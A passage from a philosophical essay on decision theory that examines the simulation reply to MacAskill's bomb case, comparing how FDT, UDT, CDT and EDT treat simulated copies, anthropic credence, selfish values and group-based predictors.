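
Armstrong still rejects MacAskill's conclusion. He thinks a predictor of this kind is like an opponent in a game, because it forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never happen. He compares it to a criminal who encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail example, refusing to pay is the better policy. This is the ex ante defence again, so anyone who already rejected that defence has no new reason to accept it.

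The simulation reply applies to the repaired case because a simulated agent sees the bomb note in the first run. The note is accurate for the real agent, but during the simulation the predictor has not yet made a forecast, and if the simulated agent takes Left, the note will never become true. An agent who reads the note can therefore rely on it only if she already knows that she is real.

One participant in the discussion observed that the predictor in effect lies to the simulated agent. To avoid the lie, the participant suggested telling both agents that the real agent's boxes depend on how a simulated agent responds to a bomb, without telling either agent which one she is. On this participant's reading, the predictor needs only the run with the bomb. It leaves Left empty if the simulated agent takes Left, and otherwise puts the bomb there. That gives the same results for the first two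 agents in the table. Armstrong's extra runs change the results only for agents who would take Right after reading that Left is empty.

### The order of the runs

FDT's verdict depends on the predictor showing the simulated agent the bomb note first. Suppose it shows the all-clear note first, and shows the bomb note only if the agent takes Right. An agent who takes Left unless there is a bomb now gets an empty box after one simulation, just like an agent who always takes Left. Being willing to take Left despite a bomb no longer saves her $100, and it kills her if the predictor makes a mistake, so FDT recommends Right when she sees a bomb.

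The same thing happens in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, as Dawn Drescher (not Gary Drescher) shows in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (2022). One predictor in the post shows the simulated agent one arrangement of the boxes, and tries the other only if her choice does not fit the first. An agent who takes one box when both are full, but takes both when the million is missing, leaves with $1,000,000 if the predictor starts with full boxes and $1,000 if it starts with the million missing. An agent who always takes one box gets the million in either order.

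*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* avoids these complications by rewriting the bomb case. It removes the note and makes the boxes transparent, crediting Armstrong's comment for the point that the original is underspecified. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do "when faced with exactly this situation", with a bomb in Left, and FDT clearly recommends Left. But the paper also removes the simulation as unnecessary, so the simulation reply is available only if the predictor happens to work by running the agent.

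### An endless past of honest notes

To make the note honest without Armstrong's procedure, another reader first proposed an oracle that predicts the agent's choice without simulating anyone, so nobody has to read a note in advance. Armstrong answered that the oracle would still have to predict what the agent does after reading that particular note, which brings back the problem of what to write.

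The reader then imagined that time has no beginning, and that the predictor has put a copy of the agent through the bomb trial every year. According to the new note, the copies have taken Right well over 99% of the time in every stretch of a trillion consecutive trials. The predictor bases its forecast only on the latest trillion trials, so it has put a bomb in Left. Since the pattern has always held, every earlier copy read the same note, and it was true each time. The predictor always has earlier trials to base a forecast on, so it never has to write the note before making one.

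Armstrong replied by reducing the history to a single earlier trial. The agent then learns that she went Right last time and that the bomb is in Left for that reason, so she goes Right again. The copies take Right to avoid the bomb, and the predictor places the bomb because they take Right, so the forecast confirms itself. In the repaired case, an agent can prevent this by taking Left in the simulation. Here, Armstrong said, the reader has stipulated that the FDT agent starts in a bad pattern. He added that an agent who cared about enough future copies would take Left and burn, trial after trial, until the predictor changed its forecast. Agents like that would never have built up such a record.

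The reader objected that the definition of FDT doesn't mention bad patterns. If all the copies had taken Left, the predictor would never have placed a bomb, and an FDT agent is supposed to consider her function's output wherever it is computed. The reader seems to be right. All the copies read the same note, so the function gives the same output for each of them, and it is better for them all to take Left than Right. Armstrong's agent takes Right because she treats the record as fixed, which is how a CDT agent reasons. Armstrong argues more convincingly that a long line of FDT agents would almost certainly not have produced this record.

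The simulation reply is weak here even if all the earlier copies were simulated and no real person burned. A simulated agent who takes Left changes one entry in a trillion. If the predictor forecasts whatever most copies did, roughly half a trillion would have to take Left for the predictor to leave that box empty. An agent who expects the others to take Right therefore gains nothing by taking Left herself. She is in the same position as the chooser in Neal's example with three simulations who expects all the others to take both boxes.

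The constructions compare as follows:

| What the predictor does | FDT's verdict on seeing the bomb or the bomb note | Does the simulation reply apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the simulated agent an empty Left box | Right | No; anyone who sees a bomb is real |
| Writes the note in advance and closes the boxes | Left, which is almost certainly safe | It could, but there is nothing to defend |
| Always places the bomb | Right | No; no choice affects the bomb |
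| Tries the bomb note first | Left | Yes |
| Tries the all-clear note first | Right | No, if she would take an empty Left box |
| Goes by an endless record of trials | Left by FDT's definition; Right according to Armstrong | Barely; one choice hardly changes the record |

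## When the simulation is shown the bomb

The simulation reply is strongest when the predictor shows the simulated agent a bomb in Left, and the agent cares what happens to the real person whether or not she is that person. Both copies then see the same scene and want the same outcome. Even then, a causal decision theorist's doubt about which copy she is supports taking Left only if she already thought she was fairly likely to take it. None of the people quoted so far calculated how likely she must have thought it, but the calculation is short.

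Suppose the predictor works as follows:

1. It runs one faithful simulation of the agent, who sees a bomb in Left. The simulation stops as soon as she chooses, so nobody burns in it.
2. It reads off her choice, and misreads it with probability e = 10⁻²⁴, MacAskill's one in a trillion trillion.
3. If it reads "Right", it puts a bomb in the real Left box. If it reads "Left", it leaves that box empty.
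4. The real agent looks into the boxes and chooses.

The error lies in the reading, so the simulated agent is still an exact copy of the real one. Let burning to death be as bad for the agent as losing D dollars (B in the earlier formulas). A real agent will take Left if it is empty, because it is free, so we only need to consider what she does if she sees a bomb. Armstrong's repaired predictor sometimes runs the agent again with an all-clear note. An agent who sees a bomb knows she is not in that second run, so the results below also apply to his version.

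### The two policies in advance

Call an agent a Left-taker if she would take Left on seeing a bomb, and a Right-taker if she would take Right.

FDT compares the expected losses of a Left-taker and a Right-taker. The Left-taker burns only if the predictor misreads the simulation, so her expected loss is eD. The Right-taker's expected loss is almost exactly $100.

The Left policy is therefore better ex ante as long as D is below about 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If D is $10 million, the Left-taker's expected loss is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, against $100 for the Right-taker.

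This settles the question for a follower of FDT or UDT. But the simulation reply is meant to persuade someone who does not choose by that standard and asks what she should do now that she sees a bomb. She needs to know how likely she is to be the real agent rather than a simulation, and what her act will cause in each case.

### How likely she is to be real

If the predictor puts a trillion trillion Left-takers through the procedure, it runs a trillion trillion simulations, and the agent sees a bomb in every one. On average the predictor mispredicts one Left-taker, so one real agent sees a bomb as well. A thirder, who weights each possibility by its number of copies, therefore puts the chance of being real at about one in a trillion trillion.

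A halfer gets half of that. At least one copy sees a bomb whether or not the predictor misreads, so seeing one gives her no evidence of a misreading. She keeps the probability of a misreading at e and splits it equally between the two copies who see a bomb in that case, so each gets e/2.

Among Right-takers, by contrast, almost every simulated agent who sees a bomb has a real counterpart who also sees one, so a Right-taker who sees a bomb has about an even chance of being real.

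| Credence in being real, on seeing a bomb | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Left-taker | e ÷ (1 + e), about 10⁻²⁴ | e ÷ 2, or 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Right-taker | (1 − e) ÷ (2 − e), about 1/2 | (1 − e) ÷ 2, about 1/2 |

The claim in an early comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that you are almost certainly a simulation is true only of Left-takers, because the probability depends on the agent's disposition as well as the predictor's error rate. As advice to someone who is still deciding, the claim is circular because it assumes she will take Left.

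Most people do not know which kind of agent they are. Suppose that before she saw anything, the agent gave probability q to being a Left-taker. Her copy has the same disposition, whatever it is. If she is a thirder and ignores misreadings, her credence in being real is

(1 − q) ÷ (2 − q).

At q = 90%, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. To be 99% sure that she is the simulated agent, she needs to have been about 99% sure that she would take Left. To reduce the chance that she is real to about one in a trillion trillion, she needs to have thought the chance of losing her nerve in front of a live bomb was about that small. It is hard to see how a human being could be that sure about herself.

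### Why both policies are stable under CDT

A CDT agent considers only what her own act causes. When she wonders whether to take Left, she therefore holds fixed what her copy does, even though the two are identical. There are three situations to consider, again leaving misreadings aside:

| | You are simulated; the real agent would take Right | You are simulated; the real agent would take Left | You are real, and the bomb is there |
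|---|---|---|---|
| You take Left | $0 | $0 | −D |
| You take Right | −$100 | −D | −$100 |
| Advantage of Left | +$100 | +D | $100 − D |

Start with a Right-taker. She has an even chance of being simulated, and if she is, her real counterpart would take Right and pay. Taking Left would save that counterpart $100. If she is real, taking Left saves her $100 but burns her to death. Her expected gain from switching to Left is

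½ × $100 + ½ × ($100 − D) = $100 − D/2.

The expected gain from switching is negative once D exceeds $200. With D at $10 million, switching would cost her an expected $4,999,900, so she stays with Right. She also stays with Right in the milder version, where a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb, because switching would still cost her an expected $400. She would switch only if the fine were less than $200.

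A Left-taker is practically certain that she is simulated. If she took Right, the predictor would put a bomb in the real Left box, and her real counterpart, who takes Left, would burn. Left kills her if she is real, but that possibility has a weight of only about 10⁻²⁴. Staying with Left is therefore better by about D. Halfers and thirders agree about this and about the Right-taker.

So each policy is stable, in the sense that an agent who expects both copies to follow it has no reason to depart from it on her own. A game in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen to a single person. A soccer player taking a penalty chooses a side twice, once before the whistle and once just before she kicks. By the second time she has forgotten her first choice, and the shot only works if the two choices match. The original game includes a goalkeeper who tries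 to guess the side. Without him, a player who thinks she chose left the first time should choose left again, and the same goes for right. The agent in the bomb case similarly has to match a copy of herself, but matching on Right costs $100 and matching on Left costs next to nothing. The paper treats agents who act both in a simulation and in the real world as having this kind of forgetfulness, and gives the example of an AI system that developers test in simulation before releasing it.

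Unlike the bomb case, Newcomb's problem has only one stable policy. With one simulation, one-boxing has an expected advantage of $499,500 whatever the agent thinks her copy will do. This is because the real agent sees the same closed boxes after either forecast, so her credence in being simulated stays at one half, and the simulated agent's choice is worth a million dollars whatever the real agent does. In the bomb case, a simulated agent who takes Left saves her counterpart's life if the counterpart is a Left-taker, but saves her only $100 if the counterpart would have taken Right. A Right-taker would have to risk her life for that $100 by switching to Left.

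Showing that Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply is therefore less useful than the reply's defenders might hope. A Right-taker is unsure whether she is real, so the principle does not apply to her, but she still finds that she should take Right when she calculates her expected losses in the ordinary way.

### The theorem about ex ante optimal policies

Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else finds no better act where she is now. Cooper and colleagues define CDT as allowing the policies that are ratifiable. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem about exact copies guarantees that the best policy ex ante is ratifiable for a CDT agent who follows thirding, so CDT allows Left in the bomb case when D is below about 10²⁶. The theorem leaves open whether CDT also allows Right.

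In the theorem's main setting, the agent's choice cannot depend on what she sees, but the real agent here may see either a bomb or an empty box. An appendix extends the theorem to such problems by varying what the agent does after one observation while holding fixed what she does after every other. If we hold fixed that she takes Left when it is empty, only her response to the bomb can vary, and the theorem applies.

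Cooper and colleagues weight each copy by how much its behaviour varies with the agent's policy for a given observation, rather than requiring the copies to see exactly the same things. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes differ in colour, CDT might no longer allow the best policy if each twin took her shoes as proof that she wasn't the other. When the predictor shows the simulated agent an empty box, her behaviour does not vary with what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so her weight can be zero. This fits the earlier finding that anyone who sees a bomb in that version is real.

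The reason why CDT allows more than one policy is easiest to see if the agent may also randomise. Suppose that on seeing a bomb each copy takes Left with probability p, independently of the other. Leaving out misreadings, the real agent faces a bomb with probability 1 − p. She then loses D with probability p and $100 otherwise, so her expected loss is

(1 − p) × (100 + p × (D − 100)).

On a graph, this starts at $100 for p = 0, climbs to a peak of about D/4 near p = 1/2, and falls to zero at p = 1. The mathematical test for whether CDT with thirding allows a policy depends only on the slope of this curve at that point. The policy passes if the loss does not slope downward in any direction open to the agent. Both ends of the curve pass. So does the peak, where the curve is flat, and so CDT also allows the worst policy there is:

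| Policy on seeing a bomb | Expected loss ex ante, D = $10 million | Thirder's credence in being real | Expected gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Right | $100 | About 1/2 | −$4,999,900 |
| Left with probability just under 1/2 | About $2.5 million | About 1/3 | $0 |
| Always Left | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | About 10⁻²⁴ | About −$10 million |

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her forgetful twin. CDT allows Dorothea three policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The last is the best ex ante, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst of all possible policies, with an expected payoff of about 1.68.

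MacAskill's stipulations leave only the two pure policies. They rule out an agent that randomises, because a predictor that watches one coin flip cannot reliably predict a separate one.

Because of the slope at the Left end, the simulation reply can also support Left where FDT rejects it. Suppose the agent dreads burning so much that D is 10³⁰. The Left policy then has an expected loss of a million dollars, against $100 for the Right policy, so FDT and UDT both recommend Right. A Left-taker who reasons by the simulation reply still takes Left, because she is almost sure that she is simulated and thinks that taking Right would cause her real counterpart to burn. Since the reply can also fail to support Left where FDT recommends it, it is a poor substitute for FDT's own argument, even for people who accept all of the reply's premises.

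### Starting from doubt

An agent with no settled policy yet still faces the problem, because she needs some estimate of what her copy does. If she follows CDT, her choice depends entirely on that estimate.

The agent from before gave probability q to being a Left-taker. If she is a thirder and D is $10 million, she should take Left if q was above about one half. Left's expected advantage is about $1.43 million at q = 60%, and Right's is about $1.25 million at q = 40%.

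For a halfer the tipping point is lower, at about one third, because she does not give extra weight to being a Right-taker on the grounds that she would then have two copies looking at bombs. At q = 40%, Left is better for her by about $1 million. The disagreement over Sleeping Beauty therefore matters here, although it made no difference to agents who knew their own policy.

On either rule, an agent who is more than about two-thirds sure that she would take Right should take Right. MacAskill designed his case so that almost everyone wants to take Right. A reader who wants to has some evidence that she would, and if that evidence makes her sure enough, the simulation reply gives her no reason to take Left.

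### What could favour Left

If the Left and Right policies are both stable, something else has to favour Left. The obvious candidate is that Left is far better ex ante. Demski defends judging policies this way in a comment on MacAskill's post. He thinks every decision problem should be stated with a "well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario", which he calls the construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under it. In the bomb case, the construction includes all the occasions on which the predictor leaves Left empty, so agents who take Left do much better under it than agents who take Right.

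MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a counterexample to an earlier version of this idea. Someone initially expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. If she acts on her old probabilities, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answered that the old probabilities favour a policy of taking whichever sandwich she turns out to like, and that under this policy she should now take hummus. The answer works, but it also shows why the bomb case is harder. Her choice on seeing a bomb greatly affects how likely she is to find a real one, whereas what she would do after tasting hummus doesn't affect how likely she is to like it.

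The ex ante standard does not need a simulation. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, illustrated this in a comment with a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 from a predictor if she calls the coin correctly and owes it $1 if she doesn't, but the predictor pays only if it forecasts that she would pay when she loses. A policy of paying earns 50 cents on average. Someone who has just lost knows that paying will cost her a dollar, and FDT still recommends paying. The employee never suggests that the loser might be a simulation. People who accept this reasoning can take Left in the bomb case without wondering whether they are real. Adding a simulated copy gives people who reject it no further reason to defer to the ex ante comparison.

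The simulation does answer one complaint. Some proponents of FDT say that by taking Left the agent helps 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 other versions of herself, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* objects that we have no reason to think these versions exist. In the simulation reply only one other version matters, and the story says that she existed or will exist. But the figures above show that, for a Right-taker, the benefit to that one person is too small.

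A promise made early enough could also lead a CDT agent to take Left. If she binds herself before the predictor copies her, both copies will keep the promise. Promising Left then causes an expected loss of eD and promising Right causes one of $100, so she promises Left. After the copying, each copy can bind only herself, and there are again two stable policies. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that if a predictor examines the agent's genes, a commitment to one-box made after her birth has no causal effect on the prediction. They therefore define "ex ante" evidentially, by what one should expect given each policy, and their theorem about CDT uses that ranking to identify the best policy. In MacAskill's story the predictor is long dead, so the agent may never have had the chance to promise anything in time. If she didn't, the reason to take Left is that she would have promised it,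 which is again ex ante reasoning.

### Evidential decision theory and the second copy

The simulation makes a substantial difference only to EDT. MacAskill lists EDT with CDT as recommending Right, which is correct for an agent who is certain that she is real. EDT's recommendation changes if she might be the simulated agent, because she then treats her own choice as evidence about her copy's.

If she takes Left, her copy almost certainly also takes Left on seeing a bomb, and the real agent burns only if the predictor misreads. If she takes Right, the real agent almost certainly pays $100. A halfer learns nothing about misreadings from seeing the bomb, so she still compares eD with $100, as she would have before seeing it, and takes Left.

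The agreement is an instance of a general result. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, rank the three standards by strictness. EDT with a form of halfing allows every policy that is best ex ante, and CDT with thirding allows every policy that EDT with halfing allows, but neither converse holds in general. When the agent has only one kind of situation to decide about, though, EDT with halfing allows exactly the policies that are best ex ante. The bomb case meets this condition once we assume that she will take an empty Left box. EDT and CDT differ in what the agent supposes about her copy. Under EDT, she supposes that if she changes her mind, her copy does too, so she can compare the two ends of the loss curve directly. Under CDT, she can change only one act at a time, and one change from the Right policy makes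 things worse.

An EDT agent can now legitimately reason that *if* she takes Left, she is almost certainly a simulation, and count this in favour of Left. A CDT agent cannot count it in Left's favour, because taking Left does not cause her to be a simulation.

She does need to be careful about how she divides her belief. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example of what goes wrong when someone combines EDT with thirding. In a game like Sleeping Beauty, one option pays 5 if the coin lands heads, and another pays 2 at each of two awakenings if it lands tails. In advance, the first option has the higher expected value, 2.5 against 2. But an EDT thirder values them at 5/3 and 8/3 and picks the second, because she counts the extra awakening once in her credence and again in the payoff. In the bomb case, the same mistake makes her count a misreading twice,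 since two copies then see a bomb. She would stop choosing Left when D reached about 5 × 10²⁵, half the correct threshold. That is still so high that the mistake is unlikely to change anyone's choice.

So an EDT agent who accepts all the reply's premises can justify taking Left in her current situation, without first adopting the ex ante standard. This is the best result for the reply, but it is awkward for defenders of FDT. The agent takes Left because doing so would be good evidence about what her copy does, and Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT partly to avoid this kind of reasoning in the smoking case.

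## An agent who cares only about itself

In the previous version, the simulated agent wanted the real agent to survive and keep her $100. Now suppose the agent is selfish and cares only about what happens to herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. Everything else stays the same, and the simulation still stops as soon as she chooses.

### The case for Right

Wei Dai set out this agent's reasoning in the same 2019 comment where he asked what the simulated agent sees. If she is simulated, the simulation ends once she chooses, so her choice has no consequences for her. If she is real, choosing Left burns her.

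| Who I am | I take Left | I take Right |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated agent | The simulation ends | The simulation ends |
| The real agent | I burn to death | I pay $100 |

Right is as good as Left in the first row and better in the second. The agent doesn't need to work out how likely she is to be simulated, because no probability makes Left the better choice. Even a Left-taker, whose chance of being real is only about one in a trillion trillion, does better to switch to Right. When she cared about her counterpart, saving the counterpart's life gave her a strong reason to stay with Left, but she doesn't have that reason if she cares only about herself.

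The simulation reply therefore works only if taking Left does the simulated agent no harm and she cares what happens to the real agent. The lack of harm alone gives her no reason to take Left. Dai's selfish agent accepts that Left won't harm her but doesn't care what happens to the real agent.

### Whether her choice is evidence about who she is

An argument of this form can fail to persuade, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing also looks better in every row of a table, but an EDT agent one-boxes because her act is evidence about which row she is in. The selfish agent's act is likewise evidence about whether she is simulated. If she takes Left, she is almost certainly simulated, and if she takes Right, she has about an even chance of being real. Suppose that being simulated is no loss to her. Her expected loss is then about D ÷ 10²⁴ if she takes Left and $50 if she takes Right, where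 D is again the loss from burning to death, so EDT recommends Left even though she cares only about herself.

But MacAskill's agent has a happy life, and if she is the simulation, that life is about to stop. This is bad for her even though she can't prevent it. Let S be how bad it is, in dollars. Her expected loss is now about S if she takes Left and S/2 + $50 if she takes Right, so EDT recommends Left only if S is less than $100. Anyone who enjoys her life would pay more than $100 to keep it, so an EDT agent would take Right, because it is better to learn that she may well be real than that she is about to stop existing. A CDT agent ignores S, since the simulation ends whatever she does.

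The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a game with a similar conflict. The players are an original person and simulated copies of her, and each wants only to maximise her own money. Pressing a button marked "sim" pays the original $10 instead of $9 and a copy $2 instead of $1, so every player gains a dollar by pressing. But if pressing is evidence that she is a copy, an EDT egoist may choose not to press, because $9 as the original is better than $2 as a copy.

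### Why UDT has no place for "me"

A UDT agent's utility function assigns one number to each complete history of the world, so she cannot reason like Dai's egoist. A selfish agent needs to rank what Dai calls centered histories, which are histories with a pointer that marks one individual as "me".

In one possible history, the simulated agent chooses Right and the real agent then pays $100. This history costs a selfish agent $100 if she is real and nothing if she is the simulation. A function of the history alone assigns it a single value, so it cannot represent both points of view. Dai concludes that UDT in effect makes an agent altruistic towards her copies, and presumes that the same is true of FDT.

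Dai later added that a UDT agent doesn't have to value all her copies equally, as long as the weights she gives them don't depend on what she observes. She could care only about the person who faces the physical boxes. But then her simulation also cares only about that person, not itself.

A defender of FDT objected that the theory doesn't specify what an agent should value and works with whatever utility function she has. In the defender's example, an agent faces a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. She wants only to get out of prison soon and doesn't care about the twin, but FDT still recommends cooperating, because the twin makes the same decision and that decision affects her own sentence. So FDT can advise a selfish agent who knows which person she is. The agent in the bomb case can describe the person she wants to protect as "the real agent", but she doesn't know whether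 she is that person.

Selfish values weaken the simulation reply more than they weaken FDT's own argument for Left. That argument doesn't require the simulated agent to care about anyone, and it applies even to an egoist who is sure she is real.

Dai considers the bomb case a difficulty for UDT as a theory for human beings because UDT cannot express selfish values. This limitation matters less for an AI, since Dai sees no sense in designing one to be selfish.

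Dai had looked for a way to build a selfish agent in an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), which describes three designs:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions.
- The agent has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, written when it was created.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

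Only the first design produces the egoist in the bomb case. With the second, both copies carry the same description, so they care about the same individual or individuals. With the third, the two copies care about each other because both have seen a bomb. One commenter under the post compared a reference to oneself to a number that marks a position in a computer's files. If you copy the number to another computer, it points to different data. Similarly, when a predictor copies a selfish agent, the word "me" in the copy refers to the copy.

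### Binding herself to Left

One reader answered Dai's 2019 comment by pointing out that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. On this view, Right seems correct only because she failed to make a commitment that would have benefited her. Dai agreed that she would want the commitment, but imagined her replying that she never made it and that, given her values, Right is now the rational choice. Dai saw no answer to this unless someone could show that her values are wrong. The reader conceded that Right would be rational for her.

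If she follows CDT, she has to make this commitment, like the early promise described above, before the predictor copies her. Shutting her eyes once she is in front of the boxes is too late, because the reasoning in Dai's table already applies. Binding herself to Left can then only hurt her if she is real, and makes no difference to her if she is simulated.

The reader then looked for a utility function that would let the selfish agent use UDT after seeing the bomb. The function would count only the copies who saw a bomb without having bound themselves, and the reader expected UDT to recommend Right with it. UDT does recommend Right if the agent takes it as given that a real copy is facing a bomb. But if she lets her policy determine whether any real copy faces one, the expected loss to these copies is D ÷ 10²⁴ under the Left policy and about $100 under the Right policy, so UDT recommends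 Left again.

Dai saw nothing wrong with the proposal, but replied that a person who adopted such a function would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think about it for a long time first. Until then, UDT would not fit her current values. Dai also doubted that people could make such a change binding without futuristic technology for modifying themselves.

Finally, the reader suggested adding up the selfish utilities of all the copies, where each copy's utility function is the one the agent would have if "me" referred to that copy. The sum contains no pointer, so UDT can use it, and the reader thought that a selfish agent would prefer to commit to it in simple cases such as the bomb. Only the real agent's share of the sum depends on the policy, since the simulated agent's share is the same either way, so UDT recommends Left.

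Dai's answer to the earlier proposal applies here too, because someone who maximises the sum cares as much about the other copy as about herself. Also, once she has seen the bomb, she should refuse by her present values to adopt the sum as her goal. Adopting it would commit her to taking Left, which burns her if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is simulated.

### Whether selfish values are a mistake

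The best argument against these values is that they are unstable. In a comment under the 2011 post, Dai imagined an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The egoist might become either copy, so she hopes the chooser will pick the two units for the other. But the chooser will take the one unit for itself. So before she is copied, the egoist would want to become a different kind of agent. A defender of FDT used much the same example in 2026, with scoops of ice cream.

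Dai listed this instability first among the open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), and said that UDT solves it only by assuming that the agent has no such values. A commenter replied that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and irrational not to. The commenter compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience that leads people to abandon their earlier plans, and thought that in both cases a rational agent should settle the disagreement by negotiating with herself.

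This gives a selfish person a good reason to change her values before anyone copies her. If she hasn't changed them, it is less clear that she chooses badly. A real agent facing the bomb has nothing left to gain from a bargain that requires her to burn, and a simulated agent neither gains nor loses by keeping it.

Dai's 2011 post doesn't settle what people should do about values that change in this way. They might freeze their present selfish values, or decide that the changes were mistakes and return to the values they had before. If they went back to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. They might also keep a decision theory that leaves the conflict unresolved, because they don't want to make decisions in too alien a way.

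### How much goodwill the reply needs

Bentham's Bulldog begins his version of the objection by claiming that decision theory generally assumes self-interest. That is too strong, since the theories take an agent's preferences as given, and she may prefer that other people do well. But he doesn't need the assumption, because a critic who describes a decision problem can stipulate what the agent wants, and a theory of rational choice should apply to selfish agents too. He concludes only that, if he were the algorithm, he would be indifferent to its output. Dai's argument goes further and concludes that an agent who doesn't care what she does as a simulation should choose as if she were real.

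One reader of the essay agreed that a purely self-interested agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The reader added, however, that a simulated agent loses nothing by one-boxing, so any goodwill towards her real counterpart is reason enough to do it. (A simulated agent who resented being switched off, the reader noted, might two-box out of revenge.)

In Newcomb's problem, even a little goodwill toward her counterpart can be enough to make an agent one-box. Suppose she counts each dollar her counterpart gains or loses as w dollars of her own. If she has an even chance of being a simulation, she should one-box if w is above 0.001.

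The bomb case is much less forgiving. A Left-taker needs a w of only about 10⁻²⁴ to stay with Left, because her chance of being real is that small. But a Right-taker won't switch even if she values her counterpart as much as herself, as the earlier calculation showed. If the agent isn't sure which she is, the answer depends on how confident she was beforehand that she would take Left. With D at $10 million, and ignoring misreadings, Left is better for her only if that confidence was above these levels:

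| Weight on the counterpart's losses | If she is a thirder | If she is a halfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 0 | Never | Never |

The simulation reply therefore gives a person with mild goodwill a reason to take Left only if she is already nearly certain that she would take it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay rejected selfish values as irrational because personal identity isn't well defined. The commenter granted that FDT becomes "kind of incoherent" for someone who is selfish in this way, but thought that every other decision rule does too. That seems wrong about CDT, under which a selfish agent who sees the bomb should clearly take Right. The incoherence is between what she wants now and what she would have wanted before the copying.

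*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* does not say whether the agent is selfish. She is the last person in the universe and has a happy life, but she could still care about a copy of herself. Her happy life explains why she has so much to lose if she is real. It doesn't settle whether she would care about her real counterpart's life if she were simulated.

The stipulation that the agent is alone is a bigger problem for the reply. The predictor is long dead, so an agent who knows she is the last person alive can infer that the simulation is over and that she is not in it. The reply works only if the simulated agent also believes she is the last person alive, and is wrong. One reader also wondered why the last person alive would care about $100. If she has no use for the money and would take Right, a simulated agent does not help her by choosing Left. So the $100 has to stand for something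 she would still miss.

### Whether identical copies value each other

Identical copies don't necessarily care about each other, though some defenders take it for granted that they do. If both copies are perfectly selfish, each wants the best "for me", so they can want incompatible things even though they would describe their wishes in the same words.

What a selfish agent values also depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If it is physical continuity, a simulated agent on the predictor's computer is not the real agent and has no selfish interest in her. If it is psychological continuity, a selfish agent might value whichever version of herself exists in a world that contains only one. When a world contains two versions, as the bomb case does according to the simulation reply, she can still value only the one she is.

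Derek Parfit's work on personal identity offers a way to reject that last step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined that he would soon die of heart failure while a replica of him lived on, and argued that this was about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, what matters is that someone continues your psychology, whether or not that person is you. A simulated agent who accepts this has something close to a self-interested reason to protect the real agent, who will carry on with the same memories and plans. But she no longer has selfish values in Dai's sense. Like the agent who cares about the real person, she has two stable policies, Left and Right.

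### If the simulated agent feels the fire

So far the predictor has stopped the simulation at the moment of choice. Suppose instead that it lets the simulation run on, so that a simulated agent who takes Left feels herself burn. Left is now worse for a selfish agent whether she is simulated or real, because Left means burning and Right means losing at most $100. The simulation reply was supposed to make her uncertain whether she would burn if she took Left, but here she knows that she would. EDT also recommends Right, since evidence that she is simulated is no longer evidence that she will escape the fire.

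The change also affects agents who aren't selfish. If a UDT agent counts the welfare of both copies equally, the Left policy now includes the simulated agent's pain every time the predictor runs the procedure. If that pain is as bad as losing P dollars, the expected loss from the Left policy is P + D ÷ 10²⁴, while the Right policy costs about $100. UDT then recommends Right once the pain is worse than losing about $100. It still recommends Left if the utility function counts only the real agent's welfare, but then both copies accept the torment of one of them to save the other $100.

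A defender of the simulation reply can't easily deny that the simulated fire hurts. The reply requires the simulated agent to have experiences she can't tell apart from the real agent's, and an agent who can have those experiences can presumably feel pain too.

MacAskill doesn't say when the simulation stops, and the agent might not know either. Suppose D is $10 million and a simulated death is as bad as a real one. Then Right is the better policy for a UDT agent who counts both copies if the chance that the simulation continues until her death is more than 1 in 100,000.

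## A predictor that goes by group membership

Most people who forecast human behaviour do so without simulating anyone. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor relies only on where the agent comes from. The predictor might instead know how she has acted in the past, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour so that she struggles to leave it behind. It doesn't have to be very accurate, since by Neal's calculation EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

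MacAskill complains that an FDT agent would take both boxes against nearly all such predictors, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. These predictors also matter for the simulation reply, because they don't simulate the agent.

### The bomb case without a copy

Suppose the long-dead predictor kept records of what people from each country did when they saw a bomb in Left. The predictor put a bomb in an agent's Left box if her compatriots usually took Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. The agent is English, most English people took Right, and she sees a bomb.

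The simulation reply does not apply here, because this predictor only looked at her passport. She therefore knows that she is the real agent, and that taking Left would burn her and save nobody. Since she is certain of each act's outcome, Guaranteed Payoffs applies to her again, and she should pay the $100.

The ex ante defence fails too. Let g be the chance, before she knows her nationality or looks into the boxes, that she belongs to a group whose members get a bomb. Her policy makes no difference to g. If D is again the loss from burning to death, the expected losses are:

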